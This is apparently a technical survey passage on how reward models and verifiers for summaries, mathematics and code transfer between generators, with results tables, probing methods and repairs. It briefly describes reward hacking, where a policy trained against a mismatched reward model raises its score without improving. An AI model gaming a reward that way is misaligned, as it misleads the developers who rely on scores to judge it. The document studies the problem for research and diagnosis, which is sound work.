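Developers can use a reward model to train a generator, which is then called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. During training, the reward model scores only the policy's own responses, so its accuracy on other models' responses may be a poor predictor of how well the training will go.

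Razin and colleagues trained Pythia with each of their five reward models. Those with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on Pythia's responses worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns higher scores without getting better. Selecting by UltraFeedback accuracy would have meant using the reward model trained without any of Pythia's responses, which was the least accurate of the five on those responses.

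Accuracy on the policy's own responses is not enough either. Training also depends on the reward variance,

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[r(x, y)\bigr],$$

which measures how far apart the reward model places the responses that policy $\pi$ is likely to write for prompt $x$. If the scores are nearly equal, the algorithm gets little indication of which responses to encourage. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of $-1/3$. They also built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave all responses similar scores, and Pythia improved more slowly with it than with less accurate models. The variance on Pythia's responses was 0.63 for the reward model trained only on them and 0.31 for the one trained on none of them, so unfamiliar outputs can be harder to separate as well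 as harder to rank.

The variance of the scores does not matter for reranking, because the same summary still scores highest when all the scores move closer together. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for choosing among finished responses. A reward model that trains a policy badly may therefore rerank its outputs well.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference on a larger scale. Its benchmark asks a reward model to pick the best of several responses, which come from 20 language models and from people. The study also had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from one generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on tasks such as mathematics, programming and factual questions. Benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the chosen responses at 0.87. This is encouraging for anyone choosing an existing reward model as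 a reranker, even though most of the benchmark's responses come from generators other than Tulu. But the reward models ranged from poor to very good, so the correlation could be high even if each model lost several points on the new generator.

The benchmark was a much worse guide to training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu generator. Some of the highest-scoring ones produced little improvement, especially those built on a different starting model from the generator, such as Llama Instruct. Results were also worse when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts. The mismatch in starting models is separate from the transfer question, because it concerns the model the reward model was built on, regardless of who wrote its training responses. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) had already reported that higher benchmark scores do not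 necessarily lead to a better trained model.

Training also moves the policy away from the model whose outputs the reward model was trained on. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) studied this on summaries of Reddit posts in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They point out that if the reward model can't represent the true preferences exactly, more data from the old generator can't solve the problem. The reward model's best fit then depends on which summaries it is trained on. In the length example, a scorer that can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better" will learn the first rule from generator A's summaries and the second from generator B's, however many pools it is trained on.

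Their correction reuses the old labelled pairs but gives more weight to those that the current summariser would be likely to write. If $\pi_1$ is the original summariser and $\pi_i$ the current one, the weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_+ \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_+ \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_- \mid x)}.$$

After standard training, a one-billion-parameter Pythia summariser produced summaries that beat the human reference in 62.9% of comparisons judged by a larger reward model. Periodically retraining the reward model used in training with these weights raised the figure to 73.6%.

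Only part of this gain can come from matching the reward model to the new summaries, because the method also changes a penalty that keeps the summariser close to an earlier version of itself. Standard training reached 59.6%, changing the penalty alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so the penalty change accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The weights were also very mild. Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating, which turns a probability ratio of $e^{100}$ into a weight of about 1.1. The remaining gain of about four points is in the direction one would expect if the reward model had become better suited to the new summaries, but the comparison used a single run and measured the finished summariser, not the reward model's accuracy.

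## Verifiers of mathematics and code on other models' solutions

Unlike ROUGE labels, labels for mathematics and code don't depend on the style of a reference. Checking the final answer or running tests gives a solution the same label whichever model wrote it. So if a verifier trained on one model's solutions judges another model's less accurately, the reason can't be a mismatch in style with the references.

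The labels still have flaws, because a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning and a program can pass an incomplete set of tests. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes its results as agreement with a benchmark's tests, which is weaker than full correctness.

### Outcome verifiers and process reward models

An outcome verifier reads a complete solution and estimates the probability that it is correct. Like SummaReranker, it is trained as a binary classifier, but each solution's label doesn't depend on the other solutions in the pool, so a pool can contain several correct solutions or none.

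A process reward model scores each step of a solution, where a step is usually one line. People can provide the labels, as they did for PRM800K, a public dataset of solutions by GPT-4. This is expensive, so researchers often estimate the labels by sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, let a generator $G$ write a solution with steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$. For each $i$, $G$ then starts again from the first $i$ steps and completes the solution $K$ times. The label for step $i$ is

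$$c_i = \frac{\text{completions that reach the correct answer}}{K}.$$

Unlike a label for the final answer, a step's label depends on the generator. A strong model might recover from a clumsy first step in 90% of its attempts and a weak model in 30%, so the same step would get a label of 0.9 or 0.3. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that the scores from such training estimate how well their own base model would continue. Only the last step's label doesn't depend on the generator, because nothing remains to be completed.

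To rank whole solutions, a process reward model also needs a rule that combines the step scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$ into one number. Common choices are

$$\min_i p_i, \qquad \prod_i p_i, \qquad \sum_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad p_n.$$

Multiplying step scores penalises long solutions, as Wang and colleagues point out. Three steps with scores of 0.9 give 0.73, and six give 0.53. Summing the log-odds of the same scores tends to favour long solutions, giving 6.6 for three steps and 13.2 for six.

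### A verifier trained on PaLM 2-S solutions

Wang and colleagues built both kinds of verifier from PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, and trained them on that model's solutions to 5,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 384 short Python tasks from MBPP. They then used the verifiers, without retraining, to choose among solutions by PaLM 2-L, a larger model from the same family, and by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

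The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over five training runs. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, so it doesn't work for programs. The process reward model uses the sum of log-odds.

| Dataset | Generator | Average solution | Majority vote | Outcome verifier | Process model, all steps | Process model, last three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PaLM 2-S | 61.6 | 78.7 | 89.5 | 90.5 | – |
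| GSM8K | PaLM 2-L | 80.7 | 89.4 | 92.1 | 92.6 | – |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.5 | 86.2 | 88.0 | 89.1 | – |
| MBPP | PaLM 2-S | 41.7 | – | 56.8 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| MBPP | PaLM 2-L | 42.4 | – | 56.6 | 55.0 | 57.4 |
| MBPP | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.2 | – | 67.6 | 67.6 | 68.2 |

Every transferred verifier beat the average solution, and all of them beat majority voting on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues conclude that the verifiers had not learned anything overly specific to PaLM 2-S. The results for PaLM 2-L support this well. The two models started with nearly the same accuracy on MBPP, and the best verifier added 15.0 points for PaLM 2-L and 16.1 for PaLM 2-S.

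The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo are less convincing. On MBPP, the best verifier added only 2.0 points. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo's solutions scored 10.9 points higher on average than PaLM 2-S's, but after reranking GPT-3.5 Turbo was 1.4 points behind. The process model's advantage over majority voting also shrank from 11.8 points to 2.9. Either the verifier was less accurate on GPT-3.5 Turbo's solutions, or GPT-3.5 Turbo's pools less often contained a correct solution when most of the samples were wrong. An oracle score and a verifier trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's solutions would distinguish these explanations, but this small additional experiment included neither.

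On MBPP, using only the last three steps' scores added 3.6 points for PaLM 2-S (the training generator), 2.4 for PaLM 2-L and 0.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The scores for early steps were thus unreliable even on the training generator's solutions. Dropping them helped less with the two new generators, which suggests that they did not transfer worse than the later scores.

### Executable checks learned from GPT-4.1

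A verifier can also be an ordinary program. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) use a language model to write small sets of Python functions that decide whether an output is correct. One function might check that the final answer agrees with the explanation. The model starts with several sets and improves them over 20 rounds. In each round, it receives examples that the current functions wrongly accepted or rejected, diagnoses the faults and revises the code. The final sets contain one to six functions.

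All the labelled outputs came from GPT-4.1. The researchers then applied the same sets to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's outputs on the same four benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics (AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench), function calls (ComplexFuncBench) and instruction following (IFBench). Five language models each wrote a set for every benchmark. The table averages their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

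| Benchmark | First set, GPT-4.1 | Final set, GPT-4.1 | First set, Gemini | Final set, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 43.9 | 68.2 | 52.1 | 74.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.1 | 57.6 | 43.0 | 58.3 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 37.8 | 76.6 | 44.5 | 55.0 |
| IFBench | 32.8 | 54.9 | 29.5 | 52.5 |

On three of the benchmarks, the revisions improved the scores on Gemini's outputs about as much as on GPT-4.1's. On ComplexFuncBench, the average improvement was 38.8 points on GPT-4.1's outputs and 10.5 on Gemini's. Of the 20 sets, 16 improved on Gemini's outputs, three stayed the same and one got 3.6 points worse. The one that got worse and two of the three that stayed the same were for ComplexFuncBench.

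But the ComplexFuncBench result may be weak evidence about transfer. On Gemini's outputs, four first sets and two final sets all score exactly 49.7, as if each gave every output the same verdict. The published F1 scores seem to be averages of two values, one for correct outputs and one for incorrect ones. If a set always gives the same verdict, and that verdict is right for a share $q$ of the outputs, this average is $q/(1+q)$. The formula fits the AIME results. GPT-4.1 solved 36.7% of the problems, so a set that rejected every output would score 38.8, and three first sets scored exactly that. On ComplexFuncBench, 49.7 implies a $q$ of about 99%. Nearly all of Gemini's outputs would then have had the same label, probably "incorrect", and a set that rejected them all would have been right almost every time.

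The checks are also easier to transfer than a summary reranker in one respect, because the test used the same problems the search had used to develop them. A set of checks only accepts or rejects candidates, so it can't choose between two that both pass.

### Process reward models that lost to majority voting

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* that process reward models are "hard to generalize across policy models and tasks", where policy models are the generators. They tested seven public process reward models with generators from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the harder AIME24. The reward models either chose among finished solutions or guided a search in which the generator proposes several next steps and continues from the highest-scoring ones.

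The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as generators. Searching on MATH-500 gave these results:

| Process reward models | Who wrote the training solutions | Search with the two generators |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics | Poor with both, below majority voting with Llama |
| RLHFlow (two models) | The same kind of Mistral-7B for one, DeepSeekMath-7B for the other | Poor with both, below majority voting with Llama |
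| Skywork (two models) | Llama 2, fine-tuned on mathematics, and Qwen2-Math | Good with Llama; the larger model also good with Qwen |
| Qwen2.5-Math (two models) | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math | Good with both |

Llama solved 66.4% of the MATH-500 problems with majority voting and 80.6% with the best combination of reward model and method. Qwen2.5-7B solved 83.6% and 91.0%, respectively. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 13.3% with a single answer and 36.7% with the largest reward model.

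The weaker reward models may simply be worse verifiers, so these large differences don't show that they failed because the generators were unfamiliar. Math-Shepherd and the RLHFlow models did badly with both generators, which either explanation would predict. None of the seven models was trained on solutions by either generator, so there was no comparison with a verifier trained on the generator's own solutions. Qwen2.5-Math's reward models had learned only from Qwen solutions and still worked well with Llama, so they did transfer between families. Liu, Gao and colleagues also found that results were better with reward models that were better at finding errors in steps, which supports the view that the weaker models were worse verifiers.

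The worst results also came from using verifiers to guide a search step by step, which a summary reranker doesn't do because it scores only finished texts. With Math-Shepherd and the RLHFlow models, choosing among finished solutions usually worked better than searching. Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest that choosing every step with an unreliable scorer can trap the search in a bad solution.

A verifier can still do worse than majority voting when choosing among finished solutions. On MATH-500, picking the solution that Skywork's 7B model scored highest gave 83.0 to 85.8% accuracy, depending on how the researchers combined the step scores, while majority voting over the same solutions gave 86.8%. With Qwen2.5-Math's 7B model, the highest-scoring solution was correct 87.4 to 87.8% of the time, about the same as the majority answer (87.6%). Summaries have no final answer to count, so a system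 can't use majority voting instead when its reranker is unreliable.

### Human step labels on GPT-4 solutions

Snell and colleagues tried to train a process reward model on PRM800K and use it on PaLM 2's solutions. They found the human labels "largely ineffective". Even choosing the best of several complete solutions was enough to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They suspected that PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K, but they gave no figures and did not test this explanation.

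They then trained a process reward model on solutions by their own PaLM 2 model, with labels estimated by sampling, and it worked well. This changed the source of both the solutions and the labels, so either could be responsible. PRM800K can still be useful for other generators. Liu, Gao and colleagues cite a finding that a reward model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and trained on PRM800K generalised better than models built on Mistral and Llama. The verifier's base model may therefore matter as much as whose solutions it learns from.

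A second comparison by Snell and colleagues is stronger evidence of a loss. They fine-tuned the same PaLM 2 model to revise its own earlier answers. On the revision model's solutions, the process reward model trained on the original model's outputs did worse than an outcome verifier trained on the revision model's outputs. The two verifiers are of different kinds, but that should have favoured the process reward model, which had clearly beaten an outcome verifier on the original model's solutions.

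The new outcome verifier also saw the earlier attempts at each problem, while the process reward model did not. The outcome verifier did only slightly worse without them, so this advantage probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The comparison isn't a strict swap, because the two verifiers are of different kinds. But it suggests that fine-tuning a generator to work in a new way can make its old verifier noticeably less useful, even though the underlying model is the same.

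### Rejecting errors from less and less familiar sources

Mohsin and colleagues tested a verifier on errors from four sources, each further from its training than the last. They trained a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to repair faults in software repositories and to write a test for each repair. The test is the verifier, and it accepts a repair that passes. They first used supervised fine-tuning on recorded repair attempts, then reinforcement learning that rewarded tests that rejected incorrect versions of the repair. Fixed rules called operators produced some of these versions by changing a boundary, a value or a piece of logic, and another language model wrote the rest.

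For the evaluation, every stage of the verifier judged the same collection of repairs, for issues that were not in the training data:

| Source of the incorrect repairs | Rejected by original model | Rejected after fine-tuning | Rejected after reinforcement learning | Correct alternatives accepted after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar operators | 72% | 80% | 91% | 80% |
| Held-out operators | 64% | 73% | 84% | 78% |
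| A language model excluded from training | 58% | 68% | 79% | 76% |
| Natural errors by independent systems | 51% | 62% | 74% | 78% |

The last row is closest to cross-generator transfer, because these errors come from real attempts by other systems. The fully trained verifier rejected 74% of them, 17 points below its rate for familiar operators. Mohsin and colleagues attribute the decline to the change in source and rule out a change in difficulty. However, the rejection rate of the original model, which had none of this training, fell even more, by 21 points. Natural errors therefore seem harder for any verifier of this kind to detect. The trained verifier's lead over the original model was 19 points on familiar operators and 23 on natural errors, so the benefit of training did not shrink. A verifier trained on the independent systems' errors might still have done better, but the experiment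 did not include one.

The rejection rate for incorrect repairs is informative only alongside the acceptance rate for correct ones, because a test that fails on every repair also rejects 100% of the incorrect ones. If 30 of 100 repairs are correct, the verifier, at its rates for natural errors, accepts about 23 correct repairs and 18 incorrect ones, so 56% of the accepted repairs are correct. If it still rejected 74% of the incorrect repairs but accepted only 26% of the correct ones, it would accept about 8 correct repairs and 18 incorrect ones, and 30% of the accepted repairs would be correct, no better than choosing at random.

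On the whole collection, the full training raised the share of incorrect repairs the verifier rejected from 70% to 87.4% and the share of correct ones it accepted from 68% to 80%, so the verifier did not improve simply by becoming stricter. The main training method rewarded individual assertions in a test for catching errors but did not penalize them for failing correct alternatives. When Mohsin and colleagues added this penalty, the verifier accepted 84% of correct alternatives, up from 78%, and rejected 78% of natural errors made by independent systems, up from 74%.

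They also tested each pairing of the original and trained models as repair writer and verifier. When the original model wrote the repairs, replacing the original verifier with the trained one raised the share of resolved issues from 31.9% to 36.5%. When the trained model wrote them, the same replacement raised it from 38.5% to 43.0%. The trained verifier thus helped both generators about equally, though one generator is a further-trained version of the other.

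### Possible reasons for the different results

Executable checks may work better than neural verifiers on another model's solutions because they can ignore wording. A test that runs a program gives the same result whatever the variables are called. In *AutoPyVerifier*, a language model first extracts the information that the checks need, such as the final answer, so the layout of the output matters less. But no experiment here trained an executable verifier and a neural one on the same solutions and then tested both on another model's, so this advantage is conjecture.

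The difference between outcome and process scoring is better tested. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that outcome models generalise more easily because their labels apply to any task, but that argument is about new domains, not new generators. Scoring each step made little difference to transfer in the GSM8K results of Wang and colleagues, where the process model led the outcome verifier by 1.0 points on PaLM 2-S, 0.5 on PaLM 2-L and 1.1 on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

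The strength of the test generator alone doesn't explain the results. PaLM 2-L was the strongest generator on GSM8K, yet the verifier improved on majority voting slightly more with PaLM 2-L's solutions than with those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two generators come from different families, so the experiment can't separate the effect of strength from that of style. The fine-tuned judges that lost accuracy on stronger models' answers are better evidence, because other judges trained on those answers did better on the same pairs.

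There is some direct evidence on step format. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the term "step OOD" (out of distribution) for the shift that occurs when different models answer the same question in different kinds of steps. The two RLHFlow reward models show how this could matter. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but one was trained on solutions from Mistral, which averaged 236.9 tokens, with 46.6 per step, and the other on solutions from DeepSeek, which averaged 333.1, with 58.4 per step. In searches with the same generator and budget, the DeepSeek-trained model led to solutions nearly twice as long as the Mistral-trained model did. Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest that each model had learned to give higher scores to solutions similar in length to its training solutions. They did not test this by changing only the length,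 and DeepSeek's solutions may differ from Mistral's in other ways.

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions, editing the steps directly in ways that should not change their correctness labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was the most affected by "step inflation", with an inflation rate of 47.6%. A reward model from the same Qwen series was among the best in the Llama test, so a verifier can transfer well between two generators and still be sensitive to the form of the steps. But a difference in layout is unlikely to explain why PRM800K failed for Snell and colleagues, because they prompted PaLM 2 with examples from that dataset so that its steps would have the same format.

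The size of the shift is hard to judge from the models' names. The old verifier was apparently worse than a new one after PaLM 2 was fine-tuned for revision, yet Qwen's reward models still worked well on Llama's solutions, which seems like a larger change. None of these studies measured how different the solutions were and then checked whether larger differences led to larger losses.

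## Finding the cause of a failed transfer and repairing it

In the invented example, the A-trained reranker scored 0.9 ROUGE-1 points lower than the B-trained one on B's pools. The gap could come from a preference for the wrong length, unfamiliar wording, or mistakes that A's summaries rarely contain. These causes need different repairs, and five checks help to tell them apart. It makes sense to start with the check that needs only the existing pools and rerankers.

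### Matching pairs for length and quality

To test whether a length preference caused the failure, researchers compare both rerankers' pairwise accuracy on pairs of candidates from B's pools whose lengths differ by less than about 5%. A preference for long or short summaries has little effect on these pairs. If the B-trained reranker leads by six percentage points on all pairs but by only one on the matched pairs, most of the loss comes from length. If it still leads by six points on the matched pairs, the cause is something else.

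The same pairs can be sorted by quality gap, for example into under 2 ROUGE points, 2 to 5, and more than 5. If the A-trained reranker trails mainly on the close pairs, it can recognise large differences but not small ones. This may be what happened to Refactor with GSum's candidates. Trailing on the pairs with the widest gaps is more worrying, because the reranker is then choosing clearly worse summaries.

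Sorting pairs by gap also shows whether B's pools are harder. If the A-trained reranker is equally accurate on A's and B's pairs with the same gap, its lower overall accuracy on B's pools may only mean that those pools contain more close pairs. This would not explain why it is less accurate than the B-trained reranker, since both score the same pairs.

### Hiding the source document

Next, researchers rerun the A-trained reranker without the article. If it does almost as well on A's pools as before, it must be relying mostly on the candidates' own features, such as length and phrasing, and not on faithfulness or coverage, which can't be checked without the article. If its selections without the article are good on A's pools but poor on B's, those features are the likely cause of the failed transfer. If they are poor on both, the reranker depends on the article, and the cause is still unknown.

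Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran a check like this on mathematics. Reward models chose among several solutions with the question shown, with it hidden, and with the question from another problem in its place. The table gives the average percentage of correct choices on four benchmarks:

| Reward model | Candidates | Single solution | Question shown | Question hidden | Wrong question |
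|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 16 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 16 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| RLHFlow outcome model | 8 from Llama-3.2-1B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| RLHFlow process model | 8 from Llama-3.2-1B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the reward models kept 71 to 93% of their gain over a single solution. The Skywork gains are small, so the Llama results are the better evidence. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly judge whether a solution is consistent. However, giving the models the wrong question removed at least half of the gain, and all of it in the Llama tests, so they do use a question when given one. Hiding the article therefore shows how well the reranker can choose without it, while swapping in another article shows whether the reranker compares the summary with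 the article at all.

A high score without the article would be more suspicious for summaries than a high score without the question is for mathematics. A reader can find many errors in a solution without seeing the question, because the solution often repeats the question's numbers and its steps have to follow from each other, but a summary has much less that can be checked without the article.

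SimCLS scores a candidate by its similarity to the article's vector, so its scores mean little when the article is empty. For rerankers like this, researchers can instead train a second reranker that reads only the candidates and compare its choices with the original reranker's.

### A text-only shortcut in multimodal reward models

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, carried out a thorough hidden-input check on multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about images. They trained one model on each of three datasets and tested every model on all three. The accuracies, in percent, were:

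| Training data | VLFeedback test | POVID test | RLHF-V test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The models averaged 91.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the others. The POVID-trained model did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V.

Li and colleagues then trained the same models without the images. Accuracy on familiar data fell by only 1.2 points on average, so the images were hardly necessary there. The text-only models did poorly on the other datasets. The shortcut is easy to see in POVID, whose makers created the rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones. A model can learn, without using the image, that irrelevant description marks a bad answer.

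Length was not the main shortcut, since the text-only models lost only a little accuracy when Li and colleagues balanced the test sets by length. The preferred answer was the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V's, so a length preference learned from one dataset would mislead a model on the other. The amount of training data also mattered little. Cutting VLFeedback from 79,000 instructions to 3,000 lowered average accuracy on the other two datasets from 79.3% to 78.8%.

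These results show that a scorer can appear to use all of its input while relying on only part of it, and that tests on data like its training data won't reveal this. They don't isolate the effect of changing the generator, because the datasets also differ in their questions and in how their makers chose the better answer.

The remedy was to train two models side by side, one with the images and one without. For each training pair, let $L$ be the loss of the full model and $L_t$ the loss of the text-only model. The full model's loss on that pair then gets the weight

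$$w = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t}.$$

If a pair is easy for the text-only model, with a loss of 0.05, and the full model's loss is 0.15, the pair's weight is 0.25. If the text-only loss is 1.35 instead, the weight is 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that are hard to rank from the text alone. The text-only model isn't needed after training, so scoring takes no more compute than before.

For models with eight billion parameters, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Models with two and four billion parameters gained less on unfamiliar datasets, at 6.4 and 6.8 points. The reweighted models were also better at choosing among 64 answers from one generator. In three of nine combinations of training set and benchmark, the standard reward model chose worse answers than the generator gave without any selection,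 while the reweighted model did not do so in any of the nine.

For a summary reranker, the second model would read only the candidate, or only its length. Li and colleagues suggest such substitutions for other shortcuts, but nobody seems to have tested the method on summaries. One risk is that the method would give more weight to pairs whose noisy ROUGE labels are a matter of luck, because a candidate-only model will often fail on them. The method could also weaken useful preferences that don't require the article, such as a preference for candidates about as long as a typical reference.

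### Paraphrasing every candidate

To test whether wording explains the failure, researchers can have a third model, unrelated to A and B, rewrite all of B's candidates while keeping their content and length. Both rerankers then score the new versions. If the B-trained reranker loses most of its lead, the lead probably depended on B's wording. Researchers should recompute ROUGE for the rewritten summaries, since a paraphrase can gain or lose words that the reference contains.

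How the two rerankers compare matters more than how far either one's accuracy falls, because paraphrasing lowers accuracy even without a new generator. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3-70B to paraphrase the prompts and responses in a common benchmark. The accuracy of a conventionally trained reward model fell by 4.9 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the type of prompt.

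Paraphrasing also preserves many differences between generators. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that identified which of five commercial models had written a response 97.1% of the time. When another model had paraphrased all the responses, a classifier trained on the paraphrases was still right 91.4% of the time. Even after the other model had condensed each response into a one-paragraph summary, accuracy was 58.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the difference between models therefore lies in the content of their responses. If the B-trained reranker keeps its lead after paraphrasing, differences in content are a plausible cause, but traces of B's style may remain.

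The paraphraser adds its own style. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that when language models paraphrase a text, its style shifts towards their own. This is acceptable as long as neither reranker was trained on text in that style.

Once researchers suspect a cue, they can edit it and see whether accuracy changes. Wu and colleagues noticed that all the correct mathematics answers in the benchmark used one format for the result and all the wrong answers used another. When they swapped the formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. For summaries, researchers could cut a closing sentence or replace a paraphrased passage with the article's own words.

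### Looking for the generator's identity inside the reranker

A reranker may also treat summaries differently depending on which model wrote them. Researchers can look for this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal vectors. They would run the A-trained reranker on summaries from both generators, save its vectors, and train the probe to tell A's summaries from B's. They would then test the probe on new documents, so that it can't succeed by memorizing the ones it was trained on.

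A successful probe proves little, because it may detect information that doesn't affect the score. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes still recognised the tense of new sentences 78 to 83% of the time, about as often as with models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. In a related experiment with random initial word vectors, the probes were right only 60 to 63% of the time.

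Much the same applies to the A-trained reranker, because it started from a pretrained model such as RoBERTa and its training used only one generator. We should therefore compare the probe's accuracy with that of a probe on the same pretrained model before reranker training, and with that of a simple word-count classifier. Sun and colleagues' word-count classifier, which used single words and word pairs, identified the right model 85.5% of the time. Summarisers fine-tuned on the same references may be harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, their classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

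*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by deleting it from the vectors and observing what changes. A later paper, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), sets out four steps, which for a reranker would be:

1. Check that a probe can predict the generator.
2. Delete this information and see whether the reranker's choices on B's pools get better or worse.
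3. Delete the same amount of random information and check that the effect is smaller.
4. Put the generator information back and check that the original behaviour returns.

The deletion should take place before the last layer. Suppose the final score is $u^{\top}h$, and researchers delete the part of $h$ that lies along a direction $d$ of length one, which separates A's summaries from B's. The difference between the scores of candidates $i$ and $j$ then changes by

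$$-(u^{\top}d)\; d^{\top}(h_i - h_j).$$

If $d$ represents only the generator, $d^{\top}h$ is the same for all of B's candidates, so the change is zero. The ranking would stay the same even if earlier layers had weighted length or copying according to the generator's identity. Deleting the information in an earlier layer can change what the later layers compute.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes amnesic probing and also activation patching, which copies information from one input to another. Researchers would copy the generator-related part of the vectors from A's summaries into the vectors from B's. If the reranker then ranked B's candidates better, the generator information was probably contributing to the failure. Both methods take a lot of work, and most teams can skip them if the simpler checks have found a cause.

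### Comparing the two rerankers' errors

The last check is to read the summaries on which the rerankers disagree. Suppose that, on 1,000 of B's test documents, the B-trained reranker's choice is at least three ROUGE-1 points better 180 times and at least three points worse 90 times. Someone reads 50 documents from each group, without knowing which reranker chose which summary, and notes what is wrong with the lower-scoring one. The second group is a control for chance differences in ROUGE. If unsupported details are common in the A-trained reranker's errors and rare in the B-trained reranker's, the A-trained reranker probably learned too little about such mistakes from A's pools. If the reader often prefers the A-trained reranker's choices, the ROUGE labels may be the problem.

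Li and colleagues automated part of this comparison. They split each unfamiliar test set into pairs the text-only model judged correctly and pairs it got wrong. On average, the full model was 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the second group, which suggests that both models had learned the same shortcut. But some pairs are hard for any model, so part of the gap would appear without a shortcut. For rerankers, the B-trained one can serve as a baseline for this difficulty. If the A-trained reranker does worse than the B-trained one mainly where an article-free model trained on A also fails, a shortcut in the candidates is a good explanation.

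### Repairs that use the old pools

The possible repairs differ greatly in what they require:

| Repair | Labelled pools from the new generator | What needs training |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or paraphrase training | None | The reranker, on the old pools |
| Training on several generators | Optional | A new reranker |
| Continued training | A few thousand, as a first attempt | The existing reranker |
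| Joint training | A full training set, with repeated sampling | The generator and the reranker |
| SummScore or SCURank | None to compute the scores | At most eight weights |

If the checks suggest that wording caused the failure, an easy option is Wu and colleagues' method, which penalises the scorer for giving a text and its paraphrase different scores. On ordinary chat prompts, this reduced the accuracy loss from paraphrasing from 5.0 to 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy across all their altered inputs rose from 78.3% to 82.6%, while accuracy on the original inputs fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. On reasoning problems, the loss from paraphrasing did not shrink (4.9 points before, 5.5 after).

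*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) penalises several shortcuts at once and reports better results on unfamiliar data. *DynaCF* (2026) criticises many existing remedies for depending on shortcuts that researchers have named in advance. That dependence is a good reason to run the checks first. None of these methods can teach a reranker to recognise a kind of mistake that is missing from its training pools.

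### Training on more generators

Training on several generators addresses the problem more directly, since a cue that holds for only one of them will fail on the others during training. The best evidence comes from reward models that Razin, Wang and colleagues trained with different shares of Pythia's responses. Training on Pythia's responses to a quarter of the prompts closed 40% of the gap in accuracy on Pythia's responses, and training on its responses to half the prompts closed 73%. This supports including the new generator's outputs in the training data. It doesn't show that training on A, B and C prepares a reranker for an unseen generator D, which the last row of the train-by-test table measures.

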